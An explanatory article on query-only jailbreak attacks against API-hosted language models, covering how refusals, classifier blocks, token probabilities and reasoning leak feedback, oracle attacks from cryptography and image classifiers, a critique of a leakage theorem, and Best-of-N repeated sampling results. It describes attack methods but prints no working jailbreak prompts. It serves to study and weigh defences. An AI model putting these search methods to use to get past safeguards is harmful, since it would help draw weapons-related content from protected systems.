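# Query-only black-box jailbreaking: how refusals and compliance guide attacks on language models behind an API

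## Refusals, APIs and the three kinds of attacker access

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on their own machines and let the public reach them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a prompt and gets back a reply. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, stay with the company.

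Providers try to keep these models from helping with harmful tasks, such as making chemical weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards and draws out harmful content. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) treats universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the main danger.

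An attacker finds a query-only jailbreak by sending prompts through the API, seeing which ones the model refuses, and using the results to choose the next prompt. Whether this can work depends on what the API returns, which in turn depends on how each request is processed.

### How a request travels through a hosted model

The first safeguard is in the model. Developers first train a model to predict text, and without further training it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. They then train it on examples and ratings that favour helpful answers to most requests and refusals to some. This safety training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden requests, and the model generates a refusal token by token, like any other response. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the existing defences ad hoc because developers train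 against attacks they already know to work, and nobody can state formally how secure the resulting model is.

Many providers therefore add safeguard classifiers, models that screen prompts or replies and block those they flag. In the design that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a classifier first reads the prompt alone. As the model writes its reply, the classifier then judges each new batch of tokens together with the prompt. An earlier design judged prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it with exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful alone.

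Reading everything this closely takes a lot of compute, so the production version works in two stages. First, a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes, checks all traffic. Exchanges that look suspicious then go to a second stage, which uses more compute and is the only one that can block them. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

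A request can thus fail at several points, and the user can often tell which. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation, distinguishes three outcomes. If a request fails the input checks, the API returns an error code. If the model declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. If a classifier intervenes, the reply stops, sometimes after part of it has arrived, and a marker labels the stop a refusal and names the policy category, such as cyber harm. Developers need this information to know why their product stopped responding (the page advises them to retry on another Claude model), but an attacker can read it too.

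### Weights, surrogates and queries

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and usually uses them to compute gradients. A gradient shows which way and how strongly a small change to each part of the input would move the output, so the attacker can improve the input methodically. If a company keeps its weights private, attackers can't do this unless they steal them.

A transfer attack doesn't require the target's weights because the attacker develops it on a surrogate model that they control completely, often using white-box methods, and then uses it on the target. The attack's success depends on how similar the two models are.

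A query-only attack uses only the target's replies to prompts sent through its ordinary interface, so an account is enough to carry one out. Some attackers use repeated sampling, sending many random variants of a request until one gets through. Others use feedback-guided search, choosing what to send next based on earlier replies.

Much of the literature uses "black-box" for both transfer and query-only attacks. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) noted that the term's meaning depends on what the attacker can do, and they distinguished a "no-box" case in which the attacker cannot query the target.

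### What the interface gives away

Query-only access varies because providers choose how much information their APIs return. The most informative output is token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one, and some APIs return these numbers, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). Developers use them as a rough measure of confidence. Attackers can use them to compare refused prompts, because the probabilities may show that the model came much closer to complying with one than with another.

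Access to these probabilities seems to have narrowed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why they had disappeared and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was not a bug. On OpenAI's forum, a contributor to the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them. However, a user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting them from both models with reasoning switched off. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, and these don't explain why the companies made the change.

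Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and the raw steps could show an attacker what in a request moved the model toward refusing. Providers mostly withhold them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the API does not show reasoning tokens, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason that users of o3 and o4-mini see only a summary. Anthropic returns a summary of Claude's reasoning or, depending on a setting, none of it. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

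OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass along the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. OpenAI's hosted models lack this feature. Hiding the reasoning of an open-weight model would protect little, since anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning.

An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities or reasoning can still learn from the text of its replies. A model may refuse flatly, refuse and offer something related, answer vaguely, or answer in full. The attacker can pass each reply to a judge (a person, a word list or another model) that decides whether it counts as compliance. A fitness function then scores each prompt by how far the reply went toward full compliance. Probabilities, scores and the wording of refusals all give the attacker graded feedback.

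The least an interface can reveal is a bare refusal or block. The attacker then has one-bit feedback and learns only whether the request got through. (The policy category on Anthropic's blocks adds a little to that.)

### Oracles and image classifiers

One bit per query can be enough for an attack, as cryptographers learned in 1998. In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, Bleichenbacher considered a server that decrypts incoming messages and returns an error if the result does not have the right format. Such a server is an oracle, which an attacker can query as often as they like to learn whether a message decrypts to the right format.

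Suppose the attacker has intercepted a ciphertext c and wants the message m inside it. RSA, the cipher in question, has a public key made up of two numbers, n and e. By sending the server c·sᵉ mod n, the attacker multiplies the hidden message by a number s of the attacker's choosing, without knowing the message. If the server accepts the result, its first two bytes must be 00 and 02, which means that

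2B ≤ m·s mod n < 3B,

where B is 2 to the power 8(k − 2) and k is the length of n in bytes. Each accepted message narrows the range in which m can lie. The attacker picks the next s in the light of what is left, and continues until one value remains.

By the paper's formula, Bleichenbacher's attack takes roughly a million queries for a 1024-bit key. Most of these are needed to find the first few messages that the server accepts, because under the paper's assumptions only about one random message in 360,000 has the right format. After that, each success roughly halves the remaining range, and the rest of the search takes only about eleven thousand queries. Bleichenbacher also warned that a server can accidentally reveal whether a message has the right format, through error messages that distinguish types of failure or through its response time.

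Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* describes a similar weakness in a different family of ciphers. Valid-or-invalid answers let an attacker recover a message byte by byte, using an average of 1,024 queries per eight-byte block. The paper also describes a "bomb oracle", which gives equally informative answers but stops answering permanently after the first wrong guess. Against a bomb oracle, the attacker has one chance in 256 of getting the last byte and one in 65,536 of getting the last two.

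Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) drew the comparison with a cryptographic oracle in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their targets were classifiers, models that assign each input a label, such as the name of the object in a picture. Earlier researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could change its label, but their methods needed the model's internals or a large set of training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues started with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and queried the target for labels. They trained a surrogate model on the answers, generated new inputs in the directions where the surrogate's output varied, and queried the target again.

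They then used gradients to attack the surrogate and sent the altered images to the target models. MetaMind's hosted classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them, and models on Amazon's and Google's services mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%. This counts as a transfer attack even though it queries the target, because the altered images are crafted on the surrogate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports the same rates for Amazon and Google with only 800 queries.

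Chen and colleagues attacked without a surrogate. Their target returned a confidence score for every label, so they could estimate a gradient by nudging the image slightly in opposite directions and comparing the scores. For a score f, an image x and a direction v, the slope is about [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / (2h) when h is small. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore had to update small batches of these numbers, favouring the important ones.

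Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It needs only the classifier's final label, not its scores. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and takes small random steps that bring it closer to the original image. It keeps a step if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. The image moves along the border between wrong and right labels until it looks almost exactly like the original.

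On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those from the best gradient-based attacks. But it made 1.2 million calls to the model, while a strong gradient attack made 16,000 calls and computed 16,000 gradients. It also worked on two commercial models from the company Clarifai, though these were harder to fool and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise. It succeeded against networks whose designers had masked the gradients as a defence, because it doesn't use gradients. Withholding information had increased the number of calls an attacker needed but had not removed the weakness. Later work has reduced that number. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions of change without first locating the border exactly.

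### What changes with language models

Image classifiers are still easy to fool. Rando and colleagues consider even robustness to small, bounded changes to an image largely unsolved. They think the problem is worse for language models, and the methods above do not carry over to them directly.

A small change to a pixel usually changes an image classifier's score by a small amount, but a prompt consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually. Gradients are therefore much less useful for attacking language models, even to an attacker who has them. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random, and note that the best attacks often come from human experts. However, attackers have more freedom in choosing inputs for a language model. An altered image has to stay close to the original, because a classifier that says "dog" when given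 a photograph of a dog hasn't been fooled. A jailbreak can be any text, so the defender has no bounded set of inputs to secure.

The Boundary Attack also had the advantage of starting from a success, which is easy to find with images, and using the one-bit answers to refine it. For jailbreakers, the first success is usually the goal. Until they reach it, attackers with one-bit feedback may see only refusals, and unlike Bleichenbacher's attacker, they have no equation to show what each refusal rules out. Such feedback can guide a search only if some prompts get through more often than others.

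An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label, but a language model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. This is because a hosted model typically draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Estimating how likely the model is to refuse a prompt therefore takes several replies. The chance of a different outcome may be small. Anthropic tells developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal.

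Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on a classifier, because "harmful" has no formal definition, while a wrong label is easy to identify. Rando and colleagues recount that early studies searched replies for set phrases and that later ones mostly ask another language model to judge them. They object that many judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the content is harmless. People without expert knowledge do not always do better, for instance when they have to say whether instructions for a bomb would work. An attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, therefore depends on the judge. It also depends on the date, since companies update their hosted models without announcing it, and a later tester may be querying a different system under the same name.

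## Why a yes-or-no reply can guide a search

In a feedback-guided search, the attacker proposes candidate prompts, sends them to the target, scores the replies, and selects the prompts that scored best. Altered copies of these become the next candidates, and the process repeats. A person, a random procedure or another language model can make the alterations, and the attacker doesn't need to know why a prompt worked. Breeders similarly improved crops and livestock for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, by breeding from the plants and animals that did well.

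### What the loop measures

Because the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, a natural score for a prompt x is the probability that the target complies with it. Let Y be the target's reply, and let J(Y) be 1 if the judge counts the reply as compliance and 0 if not. The fitness of x is then

f(x) = P(J(Y) = 1 | x).

If the attacker wants one wording to work for many harmful requests, fitness is the average of this probability over the requests. The API doesn't return f(x), but the attacker can estimate it by sending x to the model n times and taking the fraction of attempts that succeed. The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error, √(f(x)(1 − f(x))/n), shrinks as n grows.

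The attacker needs no surrogate because the query loop measures the target itself. More work on a surrogate doesn't remove the differences between it and the target. The loop also measures everything between the attacker and the model. A classifier that blocks a prompt lowers f(x) just as a refusal by the model does, and the attacker doesn't have to know which of them was responsible.

Every measurement, however, is a request to the provider, who can charge for it, log it and act on it. Each one also gives only a noisy reading of f(x), and removing the noise can take many requests.

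### The cost of noise

Suppose one prompt succeeds 2% of the time and another 4%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of samples needed for each:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, the formula gives about 1,140 samples per candidate, or 2,280 queries to compare two prompts.

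Larger differences take far fewer samples to detect. Telling a 2% success rate from 20% takes about 44 samples per candidate, and telling 30% from 60% takes about 39, but telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Progress therefore takes the most queries at the start, when the target refuses nearly everything, and fewer as success rates rise.

An attacker who wants a single harmful answer would rarely need such precision, since 1,140 queries with the weaker prompt would already produce about 23 successes. Careful comparison matters more to someone who wants a prompt that works almost every time or on many requests. Even then, the attacker doesn't have to be sure of each choice, because a loop that picks the better of two prompts somewhat more often than chance can still find better prompts over many rounds.

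Success rates estimated from only a few queries can mislead, however. Suppose an attacker tries 50 prompts 20 times each, and all of them have a true success rate of 2%. The chance that at least one prompt succeeds two or more times, giving it an apparent rate of 10% or higher, is about 95%. The attacker will then build the next round on a prompt that was only lucky. Retesting the top-scoring prompts catches this error but takes more queries.

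### When every candidate fails

In 1970 George Price, who was working on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that separates what selection contributes to a population from what happens in reproduction. For any trait z,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

The left side is the change in the population's average trait from one generation to the next. On the right, w is an individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average of its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection, which raises the average if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term is the effect of imperfect inheritance.

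The equation applies to a prompt search if z is a prompt's fitness f(x) and w is the number of new candidates the attacker derives from it. Take four prompts with success rates of 0%, 0%, 2% and 10%, which average 3%. If the attacker knows these rates and copies each prompt in proportion to its rate, the copies average 8.7%. The gain of 5.7 percentage points equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, which is a form of Fisher's fundamental theorem in biology. But the attacker has to alter the copies to find anything new, and alterations often lower the success rate. If they halve it on average for each prompt, the second term subtracts 4.3 points and the new average is 4.3%. That is still above the original 3%, but the average would fall to zero if the altered prompts kept none of their parents' success.

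If the target refuses all four prompts every time, their scores are equal and the attacker has no reason to copy one more than another. Since w is the same for all four, the covariance is zero and selection has no effect. Only the random alterations change the prompts, so the search is as random as one that ignores the replies.

Prompts that have all been refused so far can still have different success rates. If the attacker sends each of the four prompts above once, the target will refuse all of them about 88% of the time, even though one has a success rate of 10%. With 20 tries each, the chance that every try is refused falls to 8%. After 100 refusals in a row, the attacker can conclude with 95% confidence only that a prompt's success rate is below about 3%. At that point, a prompt that would succeed once in 50 tries may have given the same results as one that would succeed once in 50,000.

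One-bit feedback can therefore guide a search once some candidates have begun to succeed, but it gives little help in finding the first success.

### What graded feedback adds

Graded feedback lets the attacker rank prompts that the target has refused. Suppose one prompt would draw compliance once in 10,000 tries and another once in 1,000. An attacker who sees only refusals and successes would need roughly 10,000 samples of each to tell them apart. If the API returned token probabilities, a single query for each might show that the second prompt made an agreeable opening ten times as likely. The attacker could then choose the second prompt before either had succeeded. A judge that grades the wording of refusals can serve the same purpose.

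These scores are only substitutes for fitness, and Price's equation also shows when they fail. If the attacker copies prompts in proportion to a score s, the effect of selection on true fitness f is Cov(s, f)/s̄, so the search improves only to the extent that prompts with higher scores are closer to success. The probability of a model's first words is a poor guide when the model opens agreeably and then declines. A judge that gives long replies higher scores may lead the search toward long refusals.

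### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a general law for how much each kind of feedback helps an attacker. Let T be what the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack succeeds, and let Z be everything the API returns for one query. The mutual information I(Z;T), which they call the number of bits leaked per query, measures how much, on average, seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T.

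A simple pass-or-fail reply shows how much this can vary. If a prompt succeeds with probability p, the uncertainty about the outcome is the binary entropy

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)),

and a pass-or-fail reply removes all of it. At even odds, that is one bit. At a success rate of 1%, it is only 0.08 bits. A success would then be very informative, at 6.6 bits, but it happens once in 100 tries. The other 99 replies are refusals that the attacker expected anyway, worth about 0.014 bits each. At a success rate of 0.1%, the average falls to 0.011 bits. The "one bit" in one-bit feedback is thus a maximum, and an attacker who faces almost certain refusal gets far less.

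Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem states that an attacker who accepts a probability of error ε needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most that any one query can leak. Doubling the leakage would halve the minimum. They also argue that an attacker can match this minimum, up to a constant, by using a statistical test due to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

They tested the formula by attacking seven models: OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Besides jailbreaks, they tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions and to recover articles that they had made a model forget. One adaptive attack changed a string of tokens piece by piece, guided by how likely the target was to accept or refuse. The other adaptive attack passed each refusal to a second language model, which rewrote the request. A non-adaptive attack sent paraphrases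 without using the replies. They stopped each attack after 2,000 queries.

They compared four levels of disclosure: the answer's text alone, the text with token probabilities, the text with visible reasoning, and all three together. They estimated the leakage at each level by training a small language model to learn the statistical link between Z and T. The attacks needed about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

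Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, with both on logarithmic scales. If queries are inversely proportional to leakage, the points should follow a line with a slope of −1. The fitted slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the non-adaptive attack. The pattern for adaptive attacks also held when Kaneko and Baldwin varied how randomly the models chose tokens. Less randomness reduced leakage and increased the number of queries.

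### Where the proof fails

The measurements fit the formula closely, but the theorem is false as stated. Suppose T is a yes-or-no fact, both answers are equally likely, and each reply reveals the answer with certainty. Each query then leaks one bit, and a single query eliminates the error. But according to the theorem, reducing the error to 1% would take at least log₂(100), or about 6.6, queries.

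The mistake lies in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the probability of error to the information available. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, the inequality gives

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, recommend this form for two-way choices because the more familiar version is then meaningless. Its numerator can never exceed one bit, since one bit settles a yes-or-no question. Kaneko and Baldwin observe that the uncertainty left after N queries is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that the attacker must have gained at least log₂(1/ε) bits. That doesn't follow, because an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty can't increase the amount the attacker had to learn.

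Another, smaller gap is that Kaneko and Baldwin cap the leakage of every query at a value based on the attacker's initial beliefs. An adaptive attacker's beliefs change with each reply, so the same prompt may become more informative than it was at first. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this when they extend Fano's inequality to adaptive measurements. The usual remedy is to take the maximum over all possible beliefs and queries.

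Growth with log(1/ε) is real, but it comes from a different quantity. Let P be the probabilities of the possible replies if the answer is yes, and Q the probabilities if it is no. The relative entropy of P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log₂(P(z)/Q(z)),

where the sum runs over the possible replies z. It measures how much evidence for "yes" a reply provides on average when "yes" is true. Unlike mutual information, it can exceed one bit and has no upper limit.

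Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) showed how to collect this evidence efficiently. After each reply, the tester adds log₂(P(z)/Q(z)) to a running total. The tester stops and accepts the answer corresponding to P if the total rises above log₂((1 − ε)/ε), or the answer corresponding to Q if it falls below −log₂((1 − ε)/ε). Each reply moves the total by D on average, so the test takes roughly log₂(1/ε)/D replies when ε is small. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, when both error probabilities are at most 3%, such a test needs about half as many observations as the best test that fixes the number in advance.

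The difference between the two quantities is large in the kind of case that matters here. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a prompt's success rate is 2% or 4%, and considers both equally likely. Each pass-or-fail reply carries 0.0025 bits of mutual information about this. The relative entropy is 0.0114 bits if the true rate is 4% and 0.0092 if it is 2%, about four times as much. The formulas then give these numbers of replies:

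| Error allowed | Minimum by Fano's inequality | Minimum by Kaneko and Baldwin's formula | Average for Wald's test (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 | 1,320 | 270 |
| 1% | 360 | 2,630 | 660 |
| 0.1% | 390 | 3,950 | 1,000 |

Wald's test needs about a quarter of the minimum number of queries given by Kaneko and Baldwin's formula. Even a test with a fixed number of samples would need only about 1,530 for an error of 1%. Fano's minimum is correct, but it barely rises as the attacker demands more certainty, while the number of queries actually needed keeps growing.

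Kaneko and Baldwin's argument that Wald's test matches their minimum depends on confusing mutual information with relative entropy. They set the mutual information I equal to the average of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P), but by an inequality in Scarlett and Cevher's guide, I is at most half of that average when the odds are even. In Kaneko and Baldwin's appendix, they define mutual information as the average evidence per reply, which is relative entropy.

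Their formula is better supported when the attacker wants to recover a long hidden text. If K texts are equally likely, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I queries. For a developer's hidden instructions, K is enormous, and the minimum can easily exceed log₂(1/ε)/I. But this minimum depends mainly on the size of the secret, and for a given K it hardly changes as ε shrinks.

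Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sharp transition: an attacker who learns almost nothing per query needs about 1/ε queries, but even a small leak reduces this to log(1/ε). Their formula has no such transition, because the minimum number of queries depends on ε in the same way for every leakage above zero and is infinite at zero.

### Finding a prompt and identifying a fact

Even a correct version of the theorem would be about a different task, because its T is a fact that stays the same while the attacker gathers evidence about it. The preprint contradicts this by also assuming that T varies from query to query. Kaneko and Baldwin removed that assumption from the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but kept the theorem and its proof. Both versions compute T from the model's reply, as if T were the outcome of a particular attempt.

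A jailbreaker needs to find a prompt that works, not identify a fact. They can do this by luck on the first try, having learned nothing beforehand. Learning with certainty that the target will always refuse a certain prompt may bring them no closer to a jailbreak. If 1,000 prompts out of a million would work, an attacker trying them in random order would find one after about 1,000 queries but need nearly a million to identify all 1,000.

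The theory of identification does help to explain what makes some searches so much faster than others. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, studied someone who must pick out the one true hypothesis among M by choosing which measurement to make next. Their reasoning starts from a simple limit: the number of measurements must be at least the uncertainty to be removed divided by the most that one measurement can remove. For M equally likely hypotheses, this leads to a minimum of roughly

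log₂ M / I + log₂(1/ε) / D,

where I and D are the largest mutual information and relative entropy that any measurement offers. The first term is the cost of narrowing down the possibilities, and the second is the cost of becoming sure.

Burnashev found a sum of the same form in 1976 for messages sent over a noisy channel with feedback. In *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues give a shorter proof that the sender and receiver can't avoid either term of the sum. They suggest that every scheme with the best possible reliability has, at least implicitly, a communication phase followed by a confirmation phase. A jailbreaker is worse off than the receiver because nobody is choosing signals to help them.

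A jailbreaker who needs only one success can confirm it easily, because a compliant reply is itself the evidence, provided the judge is right. Almost all the effort goes into narrowing down the possible prompts. Suppose only one prompt in a million works. If each yes-or-no question ruled out half of the remaining prompts, twenty questions would be enough to find it. But if each query tests only the prompt it contains, the first reply provides about 0.00002 bits of information, and the attacker will need 500,000 queries on average.

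Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA came close to the ideal in which each reply halves the remaining possibilities. Jailbreakers can approach that ideal only if similar prompts tend to get similar replies, so that one success or refusal is evidence about many untried prompts. This is the same property as inheritance in Price's equation, where altered prompts must keep some of their parents' success. Experiments are needed to show whether real models respond this way, and over how large a change in wording.

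### What the measurements support

Without the theorem, the fitted slopes are an observed pattern that still needs explaining, and Kaneko and Baldwin's definition of leakage makes them hard to interpret. In their jailbreak experiments, T is a safety classifier's verdict on the reply. Anyone with the text of the reply can run the classifier, so the text alone provides all h(p) bits of information about T. Showing token probabilities or reasoning as well can't increase that amount unless p changes. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that these disclosures raised leakage by about 0.5 bits per query. The estimator may have predicted the verdict better when it had more information, or the attacks may have succeeded more often in the more open settings, which would raise h(p).

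If success rates explain the rise, a slope near −1 could appear without any learning. Among attackers who guess blindly, some with better prompts than others, the number of queries needed falls by a factor of about 105 as the chance of success per query goes from 0.1% to 10%, while h(p) grows by a factor of about 41. This gives a slope of about −1.25 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slopes are closer to −1, so blind guessing doesn't fully account for them, but a slope in this region is weak evidence that attackers were using information at the best possible rate.

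The contrast with the non-adaptive attack is also weaker evidence than it seems. An attacker who ignores token probabilities needs the same number of queries whether or not the API returns them. If only the disclosure changes, the estimated leakage can change while the number of queries stays the same, so the line is flat by design.

Kaneko and Baldwin obtained reasoning from gpt-4o-mini and the OLMo 2 models by instructing them to think step by step. That instruction can change how a model responds to a harmful request, so it may explain part of the drop in queries for these models, separately from what the attacker could read. The limit of 2,000 queries also makes the largest counts uncertain. In their conclusion, Kaneko and Baldwin say that a jailbreak without the extra signals typically takes thousands of queries, which is at or near that limit.

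The broad ordering is more credible than the law. Attackers who could use token probabilities or reasoning needed far fewer queries than those who saw only text, often by a factor of ten or more, and this held for several models and for tasks other than jailbreaking. The ordering also fits the reasoning above, since graded signals let an attacker compare prompts that have all failed.

The formula can't serve as a safety margin, mainly because log₂(1/ε)/I is not a minimum number of queries. None of Kaneko and Baldwin's adaptive attacks needed fewer queries than the formula predicts, but they tried only two methods, and a better one could need fewer. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where Kaneko and Baldwin work, presents the formula as a way for providers to decide how much to reveal for a given limit on queries. The article also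 cautions that the leakage figures are approximations and that real systems can leak information in other ways, such as through response times.

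## What repeated sampling achieves without feedback

A feedback-guided search sends many prompts, and some of them would get through even if the attacker ignored every reply. To measure what the fitness function contributes, researchers therefore need to compare the search with repeated sampling that uses the same number of queries. That baseline can be high, since a model that refuses a request 99% of the time will probably comply at least once in 100 tries.

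### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They sent up to 10,000 variants of each request, made with small random changes to its characters, such as capital letters in odd places. The attack stopped when a GPT-4o judge flagged a reply as harmful, but the replies did not otherwise affect which variants it sent. The researchers then checked the flagged replies by hand and counted as successes those that gave relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete.

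*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that after 10,000 variants, the attack had succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose optional safety filter was off. When the requests were made once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. A hundred variants were enough for 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o. The 100-variant run on GPT-4o cost $9. Random changes to images and to recordings of spoken requests also worked, though images did less well than text. The abstract of the NeurIPS version also lists the reasoning model o1 among the systems that the attack got past. All of these models date from 2024, so the rates don't show how current systems would do.

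On three of the models, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests when they altered the text as when they sent each request 500 times unchanged. One reason is that an attacker who keeps resending one wording may be stuck with a bad one. Suppose half of all variants succeed on 20% of tries and the other half never do. Ten tries with one randomly chosen variant would then succeed at least once 45% of the time, compared with 65% for ten tries that each use a new random variant.

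Some variants of the same request were more likely to succeed than others. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again 100 times each, the prompts worked about 30% of the time on average, and 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet nearly half of the successes on that model had taken more than 100 variants to find. The successful variants were therefore usually better than the rest as well as lucky, and a search could in principle select for the better ones. But Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished successful variants, so it is unclear whether altered copies would have been as effective.

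### Success after N tries

If a request has a probability p of success on each try, and the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For a set of R requests with success rates p₁ to p_R, the expected share on which at least one try succeeds is

S(N) = 1 − (1/R) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^N.

Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half p = 0.001. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every request had the average rate instead.

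| Tries per request | Easier half | Harder half | All requests | If every p were 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% | over 99.9% |

The easier requests provide nearly all the early successes. Once they have succeeded, only the harder ones remain, and progress slows. S(N) therefore grows more slowly when p varies across requests than it would if every request had the average success rate.

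Real models show the same gap. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the character-level attack on three open models, with 100 requests and 100 tries per request. On Gemma-2-9B, 4.3% of tries succeeded. If every request had that success rate, about 99% of them would have succeeded at least once in 100 tries, but only 62% did. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 11% and 17% of tries succeeded, and 89% and 92% of requests succeeded at least once.

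These models had no added defence. When Zhang and colleagues made the models assess each request before answering it, the same attack succeeded on at most 3% of requests. But the share of single tries that a defence stops is a poor measure of how well it resists a persistent attacker. In one comparison on Gemma-2-9B, this self-check stopped 99.8% of tries but let through 12 of the 100 requests, while a separate classifier stopped fewer tries (95.6%) but let through only 10 requests.

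The formula assumes that each try is an independent sample. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that a hundred tries with one fixed prompt were equivalent to a single try, because they had set the model to always pick its most likely token.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will report at least one false success on 63% of requests after 100 tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. Checking the replies against a list of refusal phrases produced at least one counted success on every request, while using a language model with stricter instructions as the judge produced one on half.

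### Where a power law could come from

Hughes and colleagues reported that their success rates followed a power law,

−log S(N) = aN^(−b),

with values of a and b that depended on the model. When S(N) is close to 1, the left side is close to U(N) = 1 − S(N), the share of requests on which every try has failed. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries cut the left side in half. Using the first 1,000 variants to predict success after 10,000, they missed by 4.4 percentage points on average for text. For the models that ended up with the highest success rates, the predictions were consistently too low.

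A power law is surprising here, because the failure probability for any single request falls exponentially with N. The power law comes from the hardest requests. N tries usually succeed on a request when p is well above 1/N and fail when p is well below it, so U(N) is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the share with p below a small value ε is proportional to ε^b, then U(N) is proportional to N^(−b).

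Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that the link holds in both directions given mild assumptions, so the average follows a power law for large N only if the success rates are distributed like this near zero. They also confirmed in Hughes and colleagues' data that each request followed its own exponential curve, and explained why Llama 3 8B had been an exception to the power law. Every request had succeeded against it within the limit on tries, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average down.

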